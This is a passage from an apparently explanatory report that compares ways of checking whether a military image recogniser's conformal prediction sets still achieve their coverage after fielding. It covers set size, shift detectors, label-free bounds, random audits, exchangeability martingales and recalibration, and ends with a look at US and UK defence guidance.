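With the simple score, coverage nearly halved on ImageNet-A, while the average prediction set grew by 0.01 labels. On the drawings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, the sets shrank, so an operator who watched only set size might have concluded that the recogniser had improved.

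Set size depends on how the network spreads its probability across labels, and an overconfident network may not spread it more widely when it is wrong. A network that gives one label a probability of 0.9 returns only that label, whether or not it is correct. Set size signaled the fall in coverage much more clearly here with the cumulative score, although the sets grew most on ImageNet-R and coverage fell most on ImageNet-A.

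Prediction sets can also stop growing as conditions get worse. In Correia and Louizos's image-corruption tests, the average set had 3.3 labels at both the middle and the most severe levels of corruption, though coverage fell from 59% to 30%. Restoring 90% coverage at the most severe level would have taken about 339 labels per set.

In the supply-chain tasks, Lee measured prediction entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability widely and low when it is confident. Entropy fell in the three tasks that lost more than 70 points of coverage and rose in the other four tasks in the comparison. An operator watching for rising uncertainty would therefore have missed the three tasks where the models failed worst and worried about the other four.

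Sets do grow in some tests. In *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024), Bhattacharjee and Jung of the German Aerospace Center proposed set size as a lightweight health check for classifiers on satellites. They added typical sensor noise to satellite images of ten kinds of land use and built the sets with a version of the cumulative score. The table gives the average number of labels per set at a 90% target under one kind of noise.

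| Network | No noise | Mildest noise | Most severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.08 | 3.22 | 6.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.74 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

ResNet50 would have raised a clear alarm, but InceptionV3 and DenseNet161 would have raised none. Bhattacharjee and Jung therefore advise operators who want this kind of alarm to choose a network that becomes uncertain under noise. They did not report coverage under noise, so the study doesn't show how much coverage each network had lost when its sets grew. Their results for MobileNetV2 at the 95% and 80% targets are almost identical to InceptionV3's at every noise level. This may be a copying error, so the 90% figures are safer to use.

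Deliberate attacks can enlarge the sets too. In *Conformal Shield*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) at China's National University of Defense Technology tested three standard attacks on modulation recognition. They assumed that the attacker had stolen the classifier's parameters and could add a perturbation to the signal, with between 1% and 100% of the signal's power. Under the two stronger attacks, which refine the perturbation over many steps, the sets grew markedly as the perturbation's power rose. Set size was a poor guide under the one-step attack or when the perturbation was weak.

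Wen and colleagues therefore added a second indicator. A receiver usually cuts a long signal into short slices, which all have the same modulation. The indicator adds up each label's scores over all the slices of one signal and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. It changed noticeably even when the perturbation had only 1% of the signal's power.

Wen and colleagues tested under favourable conditions, with signals about 40 times as strong as the background noise and attacks only on modulation types that the classifier already recognised well. They do not give a false-alarm rate, and a fading or jammed signal might affect the indicator in the same way as an attack. An attacker who knows about the indicator could try to push the classifier towards one confident wrong label, which would keep the prediction sets small.

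### Shift detectors

An operator can also test whether field data differ from calibration data. Lee applied three standard tests to the supply-chain records:

- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many functions of the data in the two samples.
- A classifier two-sample test trains a model to tell old records from new ones. Here the model was right more than 99.9% of the time.
- The population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores, compares how many records fall into each range of values.

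All three flagged a shift in all eight tasks, including one where coverage fell by 0.1 points and one where it fell by 77. Their results were only weakly correlated with the loss of coverage, at 0.19 or less.

One reason is that each task had at least 71,000 records from before the shift and 88,000 from after it, enough for the tests to detect differences too small to matter. Lee also counted any population stability index above 0.002 as a shift, while the usual limit is 0.1, so a higher threshold might have flagged fewer tasks. But the tasks also drew on much the same records. They differed in how each model used those records, which a test of the inputs alone cannot measure.

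In the field, such a detector would probably raise an alarm whenever the season, terrain or viewing angle changed. An alarm can prompt an operator to collect labels, but it can't show whether the recogniser still works. The detector would also miss the decoys in the opening example, because the images did not change.

### Estimates from unlabelled images

Correia and Louizos try to measure the loss of coverage itself without labels. They start from the scores the system has already given every possible label for each image. If the true label is one of the labels scored, its score must lie between the lowest and the highest. Coverage can then be no higher than the share of sets with at least one label, and no lower than the share with every label. If 960 of 1,000 field images have a non-empty set and ten have a set with all four labels, coverage is between 1% and 96%, which is correct but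 too wide a range to be of much use.

Correia and Louizos's theorem turns such limits into a bound on the coverage gap averaged over every nominal level from 0% to 100%. They also derive a bound for a single level, such as 90%, which is what an operator usually cares about, but they describe it as loose and of limited practical use. Sampling error also requires an allowance of about 16 percentage points at 90% confidence with 300 calibration images and 300 field images. Reducing that allowance to two points would take about 18,000 images of each kind.

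Replacing the lowest and highest scores with two guesses gives narrower limits. The optimistic guess uses a label drawn from the classifier's own probabilities, as if these were correct. The pessimistic guess uses a random label, as if the classifier's output carried no information about the true one. The true scores fell between the two guesses in most of the tests, but this isn't guaranteed. If an attacker makes the classifier worse than random guessing, as Li's altered network traffic did on one dataset, even the pessimistic guess would be too optimistic.

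The bounds worked better for repairing the threshold. Correia and Louizos reweighted the calibration images to make the bound as small as possible. With the narrower limits, this raised coverage from 80% to 88% on the wildlife photographs and from 30% to 84% under the most severe corruptions, though the sets for those images then averaged 266 of 1,000 possible labels. Under the mildest corruptions the method overshot, reaching 95% coverage with 29 labels per set when about 11 would have given 90%. Correia and Louizos therefore advise checking for a shift before using the method, which is little help to an operator who can't tell whether a shift matters.

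### Auditing a random sample

Labels settle the question directly, and an operator may not need many. Suppose someone identifies the vehicles in a random sample of field cases and counts the misses. The operator wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if coverage is still 90%, and an 80% chance of an alarm if it has fallen to 80%. The usual approximation gives a sample size of

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80)) / 0.10]² ≈ 69,

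where 1.645 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate.

About 70 cases are therefore enough. The operator would raise the alarm at 12 or more misses out of 70. An exact calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and a detection rate of 77%, slightly below the target. With 78 cases and an alarm at 13 misses, the detection rate is 81%. Larger falls in coverage take far fewer cases to detect. With 13 cases and an alarm at four misses, the operator has an 83% chance of detecting a fall to 60%, but detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250 cases.

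An alarm shows that coverage is low, but it doesn't identify the cause. A system calibrated on 19 images may have had 80% coverage from the start, even if the opponent changed nothing.

The calculation also assumes that coverage is the same throughout the sample. If the opponent changes tactics halfway through, so that coverage is 90% for the first 35 cases and 80% for the last 35, the chance of an alarm at 12 misses drops from 77% to about 35%.

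The sample must be random, but the cases that get labels in war are seldom a random sample. In the earlier example, coverage was 95% for the 200 vehicles with labels but 59% for all 1,000. An audit of 70 vehicles chosen at random from the 1,000 would almost certainly raise the alarm. If the 70 came from the 200 with labels, the audit could never find the 12 misses required to raise it, because only ten of those 200 prediction sets miss the true label. A larger sample of the same kind would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

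Even a random sample can become biased if some of the vehicles leave before anyone identifies them. The operator can find the lowest and highest possible coverage by counting the unidentified vehicles first as misses and then as hits. If analysts identify 50 of the 70 sampled vehicles, and the prediction sets for 48 of those 50 contain the true label, coverage in the sample is between 69% and 97%. Reporting only the 96% coverage among identified vehicles would hide that range.

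A random sample of the recogniser's detections also leaves out any vehicles the detector missed. To count those, someone has to search randomly chosen areas.

### Betting against exchangeability

Repeating the audit also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator runs the 70-case test every week for a year and coverage never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%. An exchangeability martingale, also called a conformal test martingale, lets the operator check after every case without this build-up of false alarms.

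The method works like a bet, with a starting stake of 1, that the data are not exchangeable. For each new labelled case, the operator calculates a p-value, which is the share of all cases so far, including the new one, whose scores are at least as high as the new score. A small p-value means the case is unusual. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were.

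Before each case, the gambler chooses a payout for every possible p-value. *Betting on Moments* (2026) requires that no payout be negative and that the payouts average 1, which makes the game fair. The gambler's capital is then multiplied by the payout for the p-value that occurs. Large winnings are unlikely in a fair game. *Conformal e-testing* (2020) states this limit as Ville's theorem: if the data are exchangeable, the chance that the capital ever exceeds c is at most 1/c. Capital above 20 is therefore evidence against exchangeability at the 5% level, and capital above 100 at the 1% level.

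For example, the gambler could double the capital whenever the p-value is 0.10 or less, and multiply it by 8/9 otherwise. The game is fair because

0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1.

With a long record of old cases, a p-value of 0.10 or less is almost the same as a miss at a 90% target. If coverage falls to 80%, the capital typically grows by about 4.5% per case and passes 20 after about 67 cases, close to the size of the single audit. If coverage falls to 60%, the capital passes 20 after about 15 cases.

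This simple bet detects a fall in coverage more slowly after a period of normal coverage. While coverage stays at 90%, the capital typically shrinks by almost 4% per case. After 100 cases it is down to about 2.5% of its starting value, and a fall to 80% then takes about 150 cases to detect instead of 67. Practical versions adjust their bets as the data come in, which limits these losses.

The gambler must also see only the p-values. *Betting on Moments* notes that a martingale with access to the full data would stay constant under exchangeability and so could never gather evidence. But this restriction can hide a shift. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) proves that no martingale built on a given score can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of that score unchanged.

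*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows how large such a shift can be. Its simulation predicts one number, y, from another, x, and changes the averages of both after 10,000 cases. The capital grew to more than 10²⁵⁵ when both averages rose by 2, but did not grow when the average of x rose by 20 and that of y by 10. This much larger shift kept the relationship between x and y the same, so the scores looked the same as before.

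The prediction intervals in that example also stayed valid and did not get wider. Coverage depends only on the scores of the true labels, so a martingale built on those scores misses only shifts that do not harm average coverage. However, it needs the true labels. Hallberg Szabadváry also suggests that an attacker who knows the score might be able to design a shift that escapes detection, but leaves open when this is possible. Using several scores at once would make such an attack harder, but running a separate test for each score requires a stricter limit on each test.

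A martingale can work without labels if its score uses only the image. Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025), in *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, built one from embeddings, a network's internal numerical summaries of images. They tested it on the same three attacks as Wen and colleagues and report that it was highly efficient at detecting adversarial images in a sequence. But a score based only on images does not measure coverage. The capital could grow because of a harmless change in the weather, or stay flat while decoys replace tanks. Evidence also builds up over a sequence, so a few altered images among thousands of ordinary ones might barely change the capital.

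When labels are available, a martingale can also help an operator choose a remedy. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) ranks each case only against others with the same label, so a change in the mix of classes does not affect the p-values. If the martingale's capital still grows, cases within the classes look different than before, and separate thresholds for each class will not reliably restore coverage. In the paper's example, the capital started to climb only in the last 2,007 cases, originally the dataset's test set, and reached about 10¹⁰.

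### Using the audit to rebuild the sets

Operators can use a small labelled sample to build new prediction sets as well as to detect a fall in coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* uses part of the sample to train an audit model that predicts where the classifier will be wrong, and the rest to calibrate new sets that take the audit model's output into account.

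In one test, 90% of the images were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% had severely altered contrast. With 500 labelled images from this mix, the standard method had 90.0% coverage overall, but only 44.3% on the images where the classifier was least reliable. Recalibrating with 2,000 images left that figure almost unchanged, at 45.8%. An audit of average coverage would not have revealed this weakness, even though the opponent could have lowered overall coverage by making those images more common.

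With the same 500 labelled images, the audit-model version that did best on this group raised its coverage to 85.9%. Its sets for this group held 8.2 of the ten labels on average, so they served mainly as a warning that the classifier was unreliable on those images. The average set size over all images rose from 1.9 labels to 3.7. With 200 labelled images, coverage in the weak group still reached 84.9%.

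The overall guarantee, like the simple audit, is reliable only if the labels are representative and the opponent has not changed tactics since they were collected.

### Official guidance on monitoring

US and UK defence policy calls for checks on AI systems after fielding, but only in general terms. The US Department of Defense's 2020 ethical principles for AI require testing and assurance throughout a system's life cycle. They also call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires regular review and testing of performance limits, particularly when a system learns or enters a new context.

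These principles do not specify an indicator, a sample size or a way to choose which cases to label. A unit could plausibly claim to follow them while tracking only set size, which would have missed ViT-B's 41-point loss of coverage on ImageNet-A.
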